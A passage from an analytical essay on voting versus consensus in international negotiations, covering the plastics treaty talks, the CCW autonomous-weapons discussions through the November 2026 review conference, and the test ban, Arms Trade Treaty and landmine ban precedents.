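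The presiding vice-chair, Johanna Lissinger-Peitz of Sweden, gave the candidates two hours and said that the committee would vote if they could not agree. They did not agree. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Highlights and images for 7 February 2026* (2026) reports two rounds of voting. In the first, 155 members voted, so a candidate needed 78 votes to win. Julio Cordano of Chile received 73, Ndiaye Cheikh Sylla of Senegal 48 and Nazia Zaib Ali of Pakistan 34. After further consultations failed, Cordano beat Sylla by 92 votes to 53 in the second round, where 73 were needed.

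The committee was able to choose a chair in a day, after failing to agree on a treaty in three years, because the default is different for elections. Under rule 45, it elects officers by secret ballot unless there is an agreed candidate and nobody objects, so an objection leads to a vote. Objections to the treaty text have so far led to more talks. Argentina regretted the lack of consensus and asked others not to treat the election as a precedent.

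Cordano's election would be a limited precedent anyway. His 92 votes were well over half, but a two-thirds rule would have required 97. The secret ballot could carry over, though, because rule 39 lets any member demand one on any question, including a production limit. Governments afraid of American or Saudi pressure might vote more freely in secret, but their own citizens would not know how they had voted.

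In his first letter to members, Cordano (2026) wrote that the election proved that the committee could work under its provisional rules. He did not mention rule 38.

### Meetings outside the rules

Cordano planned to rely mainly on informal meetings of heads of delegation over the next year. According to the research institute IISD (2026), his roadmap provided for online meetings every four to six weeks and a meeting in Nairobi from 30 June to 3 July. He later added one in Bangkok at the end of September. Vayas had also held such meetings in 2024 and 2025. But nineteen months separate the collapse in Geneva from the next full negotiating session, and in that time the informal meetings have been the committee's main forum for discussing the treaty.

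Some governments also organised their own meetings. In March 2026 Japan invited to Tokyo about 20 countries that together accounted for 60 per cent of world oil production and 70 per cent of plastics production. Britain and Senegal hosted a similar group in Dakar in May. Cordano does not count these meetings as part of his roadmap, but he attended the Tokyo one, according to McGlone and Ogembo in *As plastic talks move behind closed doors, observers worry*.

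Observers could not attend the Nairobi meeting, which was not a formal session. Rules 53 and 54 make plenaries and most working groups public unless members decide to close them, and rules 55 and 56 let observers take part, but these rules apply only to formal sessions. Cordano made the same point about observers in a July letter reported by IISD. Rule 51 likewise provides for interpretation in the six official languages only at sessions. UNEP declined to pay for interpretation at the informal meetings, citing its budget, and delegates from several French-speaking African countries stayed away.

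Observers got webinars with the chair instead of meetings with delegates. According to Renewable Matter, they could see and question only Cordano, and did not know who else was listening or what those people thought. The marine biologist Richard Thompson said that his Scientists' Coalition, which has held private meetings with around 70 countries since 2022, asked to be present on the margins in Nairobi and was refused. Excluding observers affects governments as well as NGOs, because many Pacific delegations consist of two or three people and smaller countries often rely on observers for legal and scientific advice.

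Critics also think closed meetings help the producers. In June France told other EU ministers that these meetings had given "disproportionate visibility to the least ambitious States". Sylla told McGlone and Ogembo that anyone who wants a weak treaty has to "kill the transparency". Sylla is not a neutral witness, because he had lost the election to Cordano almost five months before the Nairobi meeting and his government co-hosted the closed meeting in Dakar.

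Cordano defends himself by saying that governments lead the negotiations and that he wants "to strengthen, not narrow, observer engagement". He suggested that the 700 or so observer organisations choose a few contacts to speak for them, which he said could speed up access. Many feared this would reduce a varied group to a single spokesperson. Shellan Saling of the Youth Plastic Action Network agrees that observers lack access but says Cordano has been much more open than earlier chairs. He meets observers regularly and publishes his letters and meeting notes.

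Craig Boljkovac, an observer at several sessions, accepts that governments sometimes need privacy to test compromises. In *The Plastics Treaty Process Needs Greatly Improved Observer Participation* (2026), he proposes that each of the nine stakeholder groups UNEP already recognises nominate one or two organisations to sit in, silently if necessary. That would put at most 18 organisations in the room, which seems hard to refuse on practical grounds. But when he asked Cordano in July whether observers would meet governments face to face before March, he was told they would not.

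In August Cordano published an "aid to negotiations", a document that looks like a draft treaty but has no formal status. The Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA 2026), a campaign group, complained that he had omitted the compromise ideas countries had put forward in the closed meetings, but he had said in his March roadmap that the document would not contain bridging proposals. Harrington told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the text was bending towards countries that want a weaker treaty, such as the United States, which had circulated a memo in the preceding months. She pointed to the removal of trade provisions.

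A revised version followed at the start of December, with a new article on scope. Optional wording in the article would exclude either the production of primary plastics or just production levels. The text also states that the treaty would not regulate "hydrocarbons and their derivatives", and offers an exception for national security. KSL's *Plastics treaty chair seeks common ground as countries divided over plastic-production limits* quotes a lawyer at the EIA as saying that it "reads like the U.S. and Saudi wish list". Cordano answered that everyone has to be able to accept the treaty, and that plastic products do not count as derivatives of hydrocarbons in this text. Delegates can still choose the other options, including a phase-out of products containing harmful chemicals.

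Vayas's draft of August 2025 was at least as weak on production as this text, and he wrote it at a session attended by 400 observer organisations, so the closed meetings are probably not to blame. Both chairs were looking for words that no large producer would reject. The secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to learn who asked for what. Heads of delegation are due to meet again in January, according to Ocean Conservancy's *A Gut Punch*, and formal negotiations resume in Nairobi in March 2027.

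### Does the threat of a vote make states bargain?

David Azoulay, a lawyer at the Center for International Environmental Law, argues that in the plastics talks the mere possibility of a vote would make governments negotiate in good faith, because "nobody wants to find themselves on the losing end". His colleague Melissa Blue Sky made the same argument about the climate talks. Azoulay thinks a vote would have brought the plastics treaty "very, very much closer".

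The plastics talks offer some support for this. The producers spent days in Paris fighting a rule that nobody was about to use, so they clearly valued the veto. But the rule stayed in force, at least on paper, through Busan and Geneva, and they still did not bargain. Azoulay could fairly reply that no one believed the threat of a vote, because the interpretive statement had made it doubtful and the majority did not clearly have the votes to carry it out. The possibility of a vote may be enough to make states bargain where a body has voted before and would do so again, but it was not enough in the plastics talks.

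The threat of a vote did not produce agreement on a chair, even though the three candidates knew that a vote would follow within hours. This is only weak evidence against Azoulay, because governments can compromise on a production target more easily than three people can share one post.

Harrington makes a different case for voting. She argues that if the majority had insisted on its right to vote at the outset, the opponents would have had to decide early whether to negotiate or leave. The others would then not have spent years weakening a text for governments that may never ratify it. The United States may well be one of those governments. In Geneva, UNEP's head, Inger Andersen, spoke of how difficult it is to get a treaty ratified in the United States.

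The usual objection to voting is that it cannot replace political will. Fernando Tormos-Aponte of the Just Transition Alliance, a coalition of environmental justice groups and unions, expects outvoted countries to stay out of the treaty, as the United States did with the Kyoto Protocol. The EIA thinks the majority could go ahead without them, for example by moving the talks to another forum. Switzerland's negotiator, Felix Wertli, sees little interest in taking the talks outside the UN.

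How much a treaty could cut plastic production depends on which producers stay out. In modelling for the EIA, the consultancy Eunomia projected that the world would make 766 million tonnes of plastic in 2040 on current trends. If only the most ambitious countries acted, production would be 16 to 18 per cent lower. Adding China would bring the cut to 38 per cent, and adding the undecided countries would bring it to about 45 per cent. Winning over the undecided countries might deliver a two-thirds majority, but in this model China's participation would reduce production by about three times as much as theirs. China was one of the governments that demanded brackets around the voting rule in Paris.

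## Autonomous weapons: consensus and the exclusion of observers

The plastics committee has a disputed voting rule, but the rules under which governments discuss autonomous weapons do not mention voting. These weapons select and attack targets without human intervention. The discussions take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. The treaty is a framework, and the limits on weapons are in its five protocols, which cover undetectable fragments, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers and explosive remnants of war. The parties meet every year and hold a longer review conference about every five years. Supporters of binding rules on autonomous weapons want a sixth protocol.

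### How consensus became the practice

No rule of procedure requires the parties to decide by consensus. Rule 34 in the United Nations' *Draft Rules of Procedure of the Third Review Conference* (2006) only refers them to Article 8 of the convention, which requires them to adopt new protocols in the same way as states adopted the convention itself. States adopted it without a vote. The peace researcher Elvira Rosert explains in *Majorities, Not Consensus* (2021) that the delegates of 1980 did not vote because they could not agree on how to vote. Their failure to settle a procedure became the model for later decisions.

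The other rules do not help anyone who wants a vote. A delegate can appeal against the president's ruling, as in other UN bodies, but no rule fixes the majority needed to overturn it. Amending the rules takes "a decision of the Conference", which is itself subject to rule 34. According to the United Nations' *Summary Record of the 1st Meeting* (2007), the French president of the 2006 review conference noted that the parties had always worked by consensus and had never taken a decision by vote.

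Rosert thinks the parties could start voting by majority. She cites a 1995 opinion of the UN Office of Legal Affairs, which held that a procedure resulting from a failure to decide does not bind later meetings, and that the conference is free to choose another. She adds that a majority of the parties would be a quorum for that choice. But a quorum does not settle how many parties must agree. Reformers would first have to establish what majority is needed to introduce majority voting, the problem that troubled the International Law Commission in 1959. They could point to the two-thirds default in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. Opponents would answer that Article 8 of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons already sets a different rule.

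### The expert talks, 2014 to 2026

The parties began expert talks on autonomous weapons in 2014. In 2016 they set up a Group of Governmental Experts on the subject, open to all parties (United Nations, *Final report*, 2017). Campaigners hoped the 2021 review conference would tell the group to negotiate a treaty. Instead, closed consultations produced a "compromise" text without a negotiating mandate, according to Acheson's *Multilateralism vs. consensus in the quest for a mandate* (2021), an editorial for a women's peace organisation that monitors the talks. Human Rights Watch's *Countering consensus through humanitarian disarmament* (2021) blames a few countries for using the consensus practice to stop progress on both autonomous and incendiary weapons.

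A later mandate ran for three years, to the end of 2026. The group was to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", without prejudging the instrument's nature (United Nations, 2025). Diplomats use the word "instrument" when they have not agreed whether a document will be binding.

Support for a treaty grew in the meantime. In September 2025, Brazil announced on behalf of 42 states that they were ready to negotiate from the group's working draft. But on 4 September 2026, the last day of the group's final session, *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026) reported that diplomats doubted countries would agree on international rules for these weapons. The group adopted a report, but *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes it as heavily watered down. Magnus Løvold writes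 for Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty, and his newsletter has the most detailed account of what followed.

### Withholding the rules

The rules give observers fairly generous rights. International organisations and the Red Cross may join the deliberations. NGOs may attend public meetings, submit written contributions and speak if the president invites them and the meeting approves. The parties adopted the current version in 2016, according to United Nations records, but they reconfirm it at each annual meeting, so a party can withhold its agreement and demand something in return. No party has this opportunity in the plastics talks, because the provisional rules carry over from session to session.

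At the annual meeting of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) in November 2024, Russia would confirm the rules of procedure only if each NGO spoke just once, in a special segment after states had finished the whole agenda, and "only in a nonpoliticized manner", according to Varella (2024) in *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*. Russia argued that the chapter on observers was vague and that observers had politicised earlier meetings. Austria answered that any delegation could already raise a point of order if an observer did so. Germany doubted that an annual meeting had the power to reinterpret the rules so drastically. The United States, Japan, Ukraine and Peru were among the other states that rejected Russia's conditions.

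After several hours of closed consultations, the chair reported no agreement. He proposed that the meeting continue informally, without the UN webcast, and nobody objected. By then the parties had lost most of the first day of their three-day meeting.

Observers could still speak in informal mode, and Human Rights Watch, the Red Cross and Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, all did so during the rest of the meeting. The main loss was that the public could no longer watch. Russia also wanted the final report to state that the parties had decided to meet informally, which would have presented the format as a common choice. Most speakers insisted that it was only a practical arrangement, and the adopted text describes it as the chair's proposal, "without setting a precedent for the future".

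Russia had already blocked an agenda item on the incendiary weapons protocol in 2021, which left the parties with no regular occasion to discuss it. After the 2022 meeting, Acheson (2022) complained in *Procedural tyranny continues at the CCW* that Russia alone had overridden the priorities of nearly everyone else. The parties also spent most of the first day of their 2023 meeting on the rules, and Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 11, No. 4* shows that they held that year's debates in informal mode too.

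The 2025 meeting, which the parties had planned for three days and then cut to one, lasted 31 minutes. According to Varella (2025), in *Report of the CCW Meeting of High Contracting Parties*, the president, Arthur Sewankambo Kafeero of Uganda, said he was nominated on the understanding that the meeting would be short. Delegates skipped the general debate, set the dates for 2026 and adopted their report. The Eastern European states gave up their turn to preside over the coming review conference. Varella suggests that few governments wanted the job after so many procedural fights. The turn passed to the Non-Aligned Movement, a bloc of mostly developing countries, but a Swiss ambassador, Julien Thöni, eventually took the chair.

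### The review conference of November 2026

Russia repeated its demand in the week before the review conference. Two annual meetings, on the protocols covering mines and explosive remnants of war, ended on 12 and 13 November without adopting their agendas. The main target was the European Union, according to *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (Løvold, 2026). All 27 EU states are parties, but the Union itself has attended as an observer since 1995 and has often used its speaking time to condemn the war in Ukraine.

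Russia wanted all observers to speak in a single segment at the end of the day. Under its proposal, the whole segment would have to stop if any party complained that a statement was political. Ireland called this "a prospective veto" over what observers say. The proposal would have gone further than a non-objection rule, because a complaint about one speaker would have silenced all the observers.

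Russia blocked the agenda at the conference's first session on Monday 16 November, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026), but delegates discussed the substance later in the week. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed that the parties negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and about a dozen states wanted to finish within a year. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the campaign's mid-week count of supporters. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) describes the same 98 more cautiously, as states "supporting or open to" such negotiations.

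The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia argued that international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, already covers these weapons. By Thursday evening all the operative parts of the proposal were in square brackets, which mark disputed text, and the delegates moved to a closed meeting to negotiate new wording. Løvold's account of the mandate's wording shows how much the supporters gave up.

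| Time | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Before the conference | negotiate a legally binding protocol |
| Friday afternoon | negotiate a "framework protocol" |
| Friday night | "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements" |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

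Russia's head of delegation reportedly insisted that Moscow had given no instructions to accept "negotiations" of any kind. Supporters kept softening the text to win over Russia and the United States, and Russia rejected every version but the last.

Under the adopted text, the expert group will spend 2027 and 2028 drafting, and the parties will then decide whether the result will be binding. The new mandate covers the instrument itself, while the old one covered only "elements" of it, which is a small step forward. But both mandates contain the words "by consensus". The rules of procedure leave open whether decisions require consensus, so this wording will make it harder to propose a vote in the group.

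Thöni and the Swiss foreign ministry called the result a "significant step forward" and pointed out that consensus had ruled out an immediate treaty mandate. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, spoke of a "significant achievement" but also of a glass half full or half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, had wanted a legally binding deal that year. The Red Cross regretted the lack of a "clear and immediate" negotiating mandate, and Stop Killer Robots called the mandate watered down. Beatrice Fihn, who founded Lex International, said the mandate meant "pushing the can down the road for two more years".

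Nobody seems to have called for a vote. Løvold follows the text almost hour by hour, and neither he nor ABC News nor Jurist mentions an attempt. Someone may have suggested a vote in the closed meeting, but a formal motion in plenary would have broken with more than forty years of practice and would almost certainly have been noticed.

The supporters had better numbers than their counterparts in the plastics talks. Two thirds of the 128 parties is 86, so the 98 would have been enough if all of them were parties and voted yes. But 13 of them could have defeated the proposal by voting no, and some were only "open to" negotiations. The supporters would first have had to win the legal argument about rule 34 against Russia and probably the United States. Some supporters of a treaty are also attached to the forum as it is. France and Luxembourg endorsed Brazil's statement, but in 2024 both had described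 the convention as the right, or the most appropriate, place for these talks.

### Does consensus keep the military powers in?

The usual defence of consensus in arms control is that an agreement is worth little without the states that have the weapons. In *Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations*, Ebo and Prizeman (2026), both UN disarmament officials, credit the practice with helping to bring militarily significant states into this convention. They also argue that nuclear-weapon states could make an agreement on their weapons unworkable by rejecting it, even if everyone else supported it. The same may be true of autonomous weapons. If Austria and Brazil accepted a ban and the United States and Russia did not, the ban would not restrict the leading developers.

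The nuclear comparison is imperfect because only a few states have nuclear weapons, while all states have conventional ones. A ban on autonomous weapons could therefore restrain many armies even if the states with the largest armies did not join.

Rosert wants majority voting but accepts much of the case for consensus, including that states are more likely to comply with rules they have agreed to. She also thinks that governments opposed to a ban gradually adjust their positions when they keep hearing the arguments for it, and that this would stop if the ban's supporters met separately.

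The record gives this last argument little support. Russia has heard the case for new rules since 2014, and in 2026 it still held that existing law was enough. In the convention's first forty years, the parties banned only one new type of weapon, blinding lasers, in 1995. Rosert considers their 2003 protocol on explosive remnants weak because it makes the contaminated countries, rather than the countries that used the weapons, responsible for clearance. Supporters of bans on landmines and cluster munitions had to negotiate them outside the convention. Brazil's delegation told the 2024 meeting that having every major player take part was an advantage, but no excuse for "indefinite delays".

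Consensus also hides how many military powers would oppose a treaty. Ebo and Prizeman note that states can "hide behind" the one delegation that objects, so that a group of opponents looks like a single holdout. China, for example, said in 2024 that it supported negotiating a concise legal instrument once the parties agreed on what counts as an autonomous weapon. Because of Russia's refusals, the parties never learned how firm that support was, which a vote would have shown.

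Governments could also compromise between a veto and a majority vote. Rosert proposes allowing decisions by a two-thirds majority as a last resort. Ebo and Prizeman describe a practice that needs no rule change. Under it, a state can let a decision through but dissociate itself from parts of it and not consider itself bound by them. Ebo and Prizeman see a risk that governments will pick and choose among their commitments.

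Russia kept opposing the word "negotiate" even though it could have dissociated itself in Geneva or declined to join the protocol later. This suggests that Russia expected a treaty among other states to cause it some trouble, perhaps by making its own weapons harder to defend in public. If so, a ban without the main military powers might have more effect than the defenders of consensus assume.

Campaigners are already seeking another forum. The head of the Norwegian Red Cross, Grete Herlofson, called for a parallel process before the review conference opened. Stop Killer Robots favours the UN General Assembly as a forum that "cannot be stymied by abuse of consensus". In 2024 the Assembly agreed to hold informal talks in New York that are also open to states outside the convention.

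## Arms treaties moved to another forum and put to a vote

Governments that want to move negotiations on autonomous weapons out of Geneva have precedents. Supporters of a nuclear test ban left a consensus forum in 1996, as did supporters of a landmine ban in 1997 and an arms trade treaty in 2013. Scholars call this forum-shifting. Each move led to the adoption of a treaty, but the three treaties have fared very differently, largely because of which countries chose to ratify them and whose ratification was required for them to take effect.

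### The nuclear test ban

The Conference on Disarmament in Geneva is a standing forum where a limited group of states negotiates arms treaties by consensus. In 1993 the UN General Assembly unanimously asked it to write a ban on all nuclear test explosions, and by the summer of 1996 its Dutch chair, Jaap Ramaker, had a final draft. IPPNW's *30 years later* (2026), a short history by a doctors' campaign against nuclear weapons, lists the main complaints about the draft: the nuclear powers could still improve their weapons through computer simulations and laboratory tests, and they made no direct commitment to further disarmament.

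India refused to accept the draft. It also refused to let the conference send its negotiators' report to the General Assembly, which left the text stuck in Geneva.

Australia bypassed the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva by taking the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty to the UN General Assembly. In December 1995 the Assembly had passed resolution 50/65, which said it was ready to return to the subject before its next annual session to endorse a finished treaty. In August 1996 the Australian ambassador, Richard Butler, asked the Assembly to reopen that agenda item and submitted the treaty text with a letter of his own. Any UN member can circulate a document this way, regardless of what the conference has agreed.

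Butler defended the move on 9 September, according to the UN General Assembly's *General Assembly Official Records, Fiftieth Session, 123rd plenary meeting* (1996). He argued that the Assembly had set up the conference, approved its budget and asked it for this treaty, so one conference member could not keep the treaty from the Assembly. India could stay out of the treaty but could not stop others from joining. He also insisted that the case was exceptional and set no precedent. China supported the treaty but regretted that the conference had been bypassed, and it too wanted no precedent. Egypt thought the negotiators could have settled some of the disputed points with more time, according to the next day's record from the UN General Assembly (1996). They might have, but India objected to the treaty's basic terms, and a few more months would probably not have changed that.

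The Assembly voted 158 to 3 for the treaty on 10 September, with 5 abstentions and 19 members not voting (official voting record, UN General Assembly, *Comprehensive nuclear-test-ban treaty*, 1996). India, Bhutan and Libya voted against. A two-thirds majority of the 161 votes cast would have required 108, so India would have lost under any ordinary majority rule.

The 126 sponsors had asked the Assembly to adopt the text unchanged. The Marshall Islands, which was not a member of the Geneva conference and had never been able to raise its concerns there, agreed not to propose amendments. Reopening one clause would have invited other states to reopen others. But adopting the text unchanged also meant adopting the clause on entry into force, which allowed India, among other states, to keep the treaty from taking effect.

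### The Arms Trade Treaty

The Assembly itself convened the conferences on the arms trade but required them to work by consensus. The first failed in July 2012, when the United States blocked agreement. The second met in New York from 18 to 28 March 2013 and failed because Iran, North Korea and Syria opposed the treaty, according to Northeastern University School of Law's *UN Votes to Adopt Arms Trade Treaty* (2013). Supporters then put the treaty to the Assembly as a draft resolution, which no single state can veto.

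The General Assembly adopted the Arms Trade Treaty on 2 April 2013, five days after the conference closed. The UN press release *Overwhelming Majority of States in General Assembly Say ‘Yes’ to Arms Trade* gives the vote as 154 to 3, with 23 abstentions. The three opponents were the states that had blocked consensus at the conference. MercoPress' *UN approves first-ever historic arms trade treaty* (2013) reported that China, Russia and India abstained. Even if every abstaining state had voted no, the treaty would have had 154 of 180 votes.

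The treaty covers eight categories of weapons, from battle tanks to small arms, and requires exporters to assess how buyers might misuse them. The blog post *We have an Arms Trade Treaty! But the hard work starts now* (2013) called it much stronger than the July 2012 draft and half-jokingly suggested thanking the United States for blocking that draft. One remaining gap was ammunition, which a campaigner acknowledged in Amnesty International's *UN puts human rights at heart of historic Arms Trade Treaty* (2013) is "not fully included in all the treaty provisions". Negotiators had spent both conferences looking for wording that no state would block, and their concessions probably stayed in the text after states lost their veto.

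More than 110 states have joined the Arms Trade Treaty. A state's vote on a text is evidently a poor guide to whether it will join. China abstained but acceded in 2020, while the United States voted for the treaty and signed it, then told the UN in 2019 that it did not intend to ratify. Russia and India remain outside.

### The landmine ban

Supporters of a landmine ban started a new negotiation and decided who could vote in it, rather than moving a finished text from one forum to another.

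In May 1996 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons tightened their rules on mines but could not agree on a ban, which more than 40 states already supported. Canada invited the states in favour of a ban to Ottawa that October. At the end of the meeting its foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, asked all governments to return within about a year to sign a treaty. His call surprised the delegates, according to *An international ban on anti-personnel mines* (Maslen and Herby, 1998), written by two Red Cross lawyers who took part in the later negotiations. In December the UN General Assembly voted 157 to none, with 10 abstentions, to urge states to pursue a ban. By then Austria had circulated a first draft of the treaty.

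At a conference in Brussels in June 1997, 97 of the 156 states attending signed a declaration that the treaty should ban the use, stockpiling, production and transfer of anti-personnel mines. The declaration was procedurally important because Norway, which was hosting the final negotiation in Oslo that September, drafted rules under which only states that had formally supported it could vote. Other states could attend as observers. If consensus failed, a two-thirds majority would decide. Norway modelled the rules on those used for the 1977 protocols to the Geneva Conventions, so voting had a precedent in the law of war. The Oslo conference adopted the rules by consensus.

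These rules changed what the United States could achieve. It became a full participant in August 1997, shortly before the talks opened. According to *Stage Three Of The Ottawa Process* (Velin, 1997), it wanted to keep a system that scattered anti-tank and anti-personnel mines together, to go on using mines in Korea, and to be able to withdraw if attacked or, failing that, to have a long deferral period with much the same effect. In a consensus forum, it could have blocked the strong text until it got these exceptions, but in Oslo it needed the support of two thirds of the voters. The African delegations, about a third of the full participants, were determined to have a ban without exceptions.

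The Oslo conference never held a vote. The American delegation asked for a 24-hour pause on 16 September, and the plenary granted it, according to the ICRC's *Oslo Diplomatic Conference on an international total ban on anti-personnel landmines*. The United States withdrew instead of forcing a vote it knew it would lose, and the others adopted the treaty on 18 September. Velin quotes a participant who said the chair, Jacob Selebi of South Africa, could simply state where most of the views lay. This is better evidence than anything in the plastics talks that the possibility of a vote can influence negotiations even if no vote is held, because delegates in Oslo did not dispute the voting rule and could count the votes. The threat of a vote let the majority keep its text but did not produce a compromise with the main objector.

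### Campaigners in the room

The International Campaign to Ban Landmines, a coalition of NGOs, was an official observer in Oslo, with the same status as the UN and the Red Cross, and could speak and propose wording. Some campaigners had a stronger position because at least four governments (Australia, Austria, Canada and the Netherlands) each put an NGO representative on their delegation. According to Velin, some of these representatives negotiated the article on international assistance as full diplomats, which was extremely unusual in arms control.

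Their influence is easiest to see in the provisions for survivors. The Brussels declaration had not stressed help for mine victims, but the final treaty requires states to help provide care and rehabilitation if they are able to. The campaign proposed the words on survivors' social and economic reintegration. The campaign and the Red Cross also called for a tighter definition of an anti-personnel mine, and got it. The campaign failed to get a strict numerical limit on the mines that armies may keep for training. The text allows "the minimum number absolutely necessary", which several delegations took to mean one or two thousand.

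No state in Oslo could silence the campaign the way Russia has tried to silence observers in the autonomous weapons talks. But NGOs were welcome partly because every voting government had already endorsed their main aim. Agreeing on NGO access is harder at conferences that include a treaty's opponents.

The opponents were mostly absent. China, Russia and India came as observers or not at all, and Russia warned that the treaty "cannot be considered as universal", according to The Irish Times' *Oslo conference adopts draft treaty on landmines without US approval*. The Arms Control Association estimated that the likely non-signatories accounted for half or more of the world's past activity with these mines. Delegates told Velin that weakening the text for the United States would have been pointless because China and Russia still would not have joined. One senior source complained to her that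 the loose verification provisions amounted to telling those states "to go away".

Some 120 governments signed the treaty in Ottawa that December, and 166 states were parties by 2025.

### Forty-four named states or any fifty

| Treaty | Adoption | Ratifications needed | Entry into force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test ban | 158 to 3, 5 abstentions | 44 named states | not after 30 years |
| Landmine ban | no vote held | any 40 | about 18 months after adoption |
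| Arms Trade Treaty | 154 to 3, 23 abstentions | any 50 | about 21 months after adoption |

The test ban takes effect 180 days after all 44 states in its second annex have ratified it. These are the members of the Geneva conference that had nuclear power or research reactors, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)*. The list includes every state known or believed to have nuclear weapons and many that have never had any, such as Austria.

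The clause protects each nuclear-armed state from giving up tests while a rival remains free to test, but it also gives every state on the list a veto. A speaker in the Assembly debate objected that the treaty could not take effect until India, among others, signed and ratified it, and said that treaties are made through "voluntary agreements", according to a United Nations press summary (1996). The clause could not force India to do anything, but it made India's refusal far more damaging. India lost the vote by 155 votes and kept its power to stop the treaty from taking effect.

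By July 2026, 179 states had ratified the treaty, according to *Tonga Ratifies CTBT, Completing Treaty Universalisation in Pacific Region* (2026), a release from the CTBTO, the organisation preparing to run it. Only 35 of them are among the states that must ratify before the treaty can take effect, so the other 144 ratifications do not bring that any closer. Nine required ratifications are missing. India, North Korea and Pakistan have never signed, while the United States, Russia, China, Israel, Iran and Egypt have signed but have no ratification in place. Seven of the nine states voted for the treaty in 1996. India voted against it, and North Korea did not vote.

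Requiring a long list of states to ratify is risky even if all of them are well disposed. If each of the 44 had a 98 per cent chance of ratifying, independently of the others, the chance that all would ratify would be about 41 per cent. With five named states, it would be about 90 per cent. In practice, governments also respond to one another's decisions. Russia ratified in 2000 and revoked its ratification in 2023, saying it was mirroring the United States, which has never ratified.

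The Arms Trade Treaty could enter into force once any 50 states had ratified it, so no single state could block it. The early members soon had a working treaty with regular meetings. The weakness of this rule is that the 50 need not include any large exporter, and an exporter that joins early accepts limits that its competitors do not.

The negotiators in Oslo argued about the same trade-off, according to Maslen and Herby. Some states thought 40 ratifications were too many to require. The Red Cross pointed out that the Geneva Conventions had needed only two, and argued that a ban would do good even among a few countries. Other states saw giving up mines as a security risk and wanted more than 40 states to take that risk together. The negotiators settled on 40, and Belgium suggested an addition that let the first states to ratify apply the main prohibitions provisionally before the treaty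 took effect.

If any 50 ratifications had been enough, the test ban would have been in force long ago. It would bind Britain and France but not the United States, China, India or Pakistan. It would also have made Russia's reversal more awkward, since Russia would have had to withdraw under the treaty's own terms instead of revoking its ratification. But some of the seven holdouts may have voted yes only because the treaty could not take effect without them, and Britain and France might not have ratified a treaty that left others free to test.

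### A monitoring system without a treaty in force

The signatories set up a preparatory commission in November 1996 without waiting for the 44 required ratifications, and it has been building the monitoring system ever since. The CTBTO counts 307 certified facilities out of a planned 337. They monitor for explosions underground, underwater and in the air, and sample the air for radioactive particles. The underwater network reached full coverage for the first time in July 2026, according to CTBTO's *HA08 North repaired* (2026).

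The commission cannot inspect suspected test sites. Any party may request an inspection, but the treaty has no parties until it enters into force. Until then, the commission can only hold practice inspections. About 250 experts from more than 60 countries were taking part in one in November 2026, according to Kommersant's *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям* (2026), an interview with the organisation's head, Robert Floyd. The treaty's decision-making rules, which are also not yet in use, allow its conference to take a two-thirds vote if a 24-hour search for consensus fails, according to the text reprinted by the Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026). The monitoring also depends on governments paying for a treaty not yet in force, and The Brussels Times' *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (2026)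 reported in August that money problems were threatening it.

Even so, testing has nearly stopped. Floyd told The Astana Times (*Nuclear Test Ban Body Maintains Meaningful Engagement with Holdout States*) that governments carried out more than 2,000 tests in the four decades after 1945 and fewer than a dozen since the treaty was introduced. The only states known to have tested since then are India, Pakistan and North Korea, the three on the list that never signed.

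The treaty deserves only part of the credit for this restraint. The United States and Russia had stopped testing before the negotiations began, and a government that plans to test has little reason to sign. Still, signatories have a legal duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose, and a monitoring network that would probably detect a test discourages cheating. Floyd called Russia's revocation "deeply regrettable" but stressed that Russia is still a signatory. The restraint is now less secure. In late 2025 both the United States and Russia threatened to resume testing (Lederer, 2026, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*), and Donald Trump accused Russia and China of having tested already, which both deny.

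### Leaving the landmine ban

Between June and August 2025, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they were leaving the landmine ban. Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, calls it the largest number of exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty. All five cited Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The Baltic states had left by the end of December, and Poland was the last to leave, on 20 February 2026, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). About 160 parties remain.

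The withdrawal clause was another compromise from Oslo. Some governments had wanted no right to withdraw, because states would be most tempted to use it in wartime. The Austrian draft allowed withdrawal on 90 days' notice. Under the final text, withdrawal takes six months, and a state that is at war when the six months end remains bound until the war is over. The five were at peace, so their withdrawals took effect after six months. Ukraine was at war and could not leave, so in July 2025 it announced that it was "suspending" the treaty. The other parties replied that the treaty does not allow suspension, but they cannot enforce this.

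Finland, Lithuania and Poland also plan to produce mines again. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) reports that at least 6,929 people were killed or injured in 2025, the highest total since 2020, and attributes this partly to the new use and production of mines.

The United States never joined the Mine Ban Treaty, yet for more than two decades it produced no new mines, used them only once, in Afghanistan in 2002, and paid more than any other country for clearance. In 2024 it broke its own policy on transfers by supplying mines to Ukraine. The treaty seems to have influenced US policy anyway, although domestic politics and the lack of a major need for mines may explain much of the restraint. In December 2025 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ended the restrictive policy with a memo.

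### When a treaty depends on a few states

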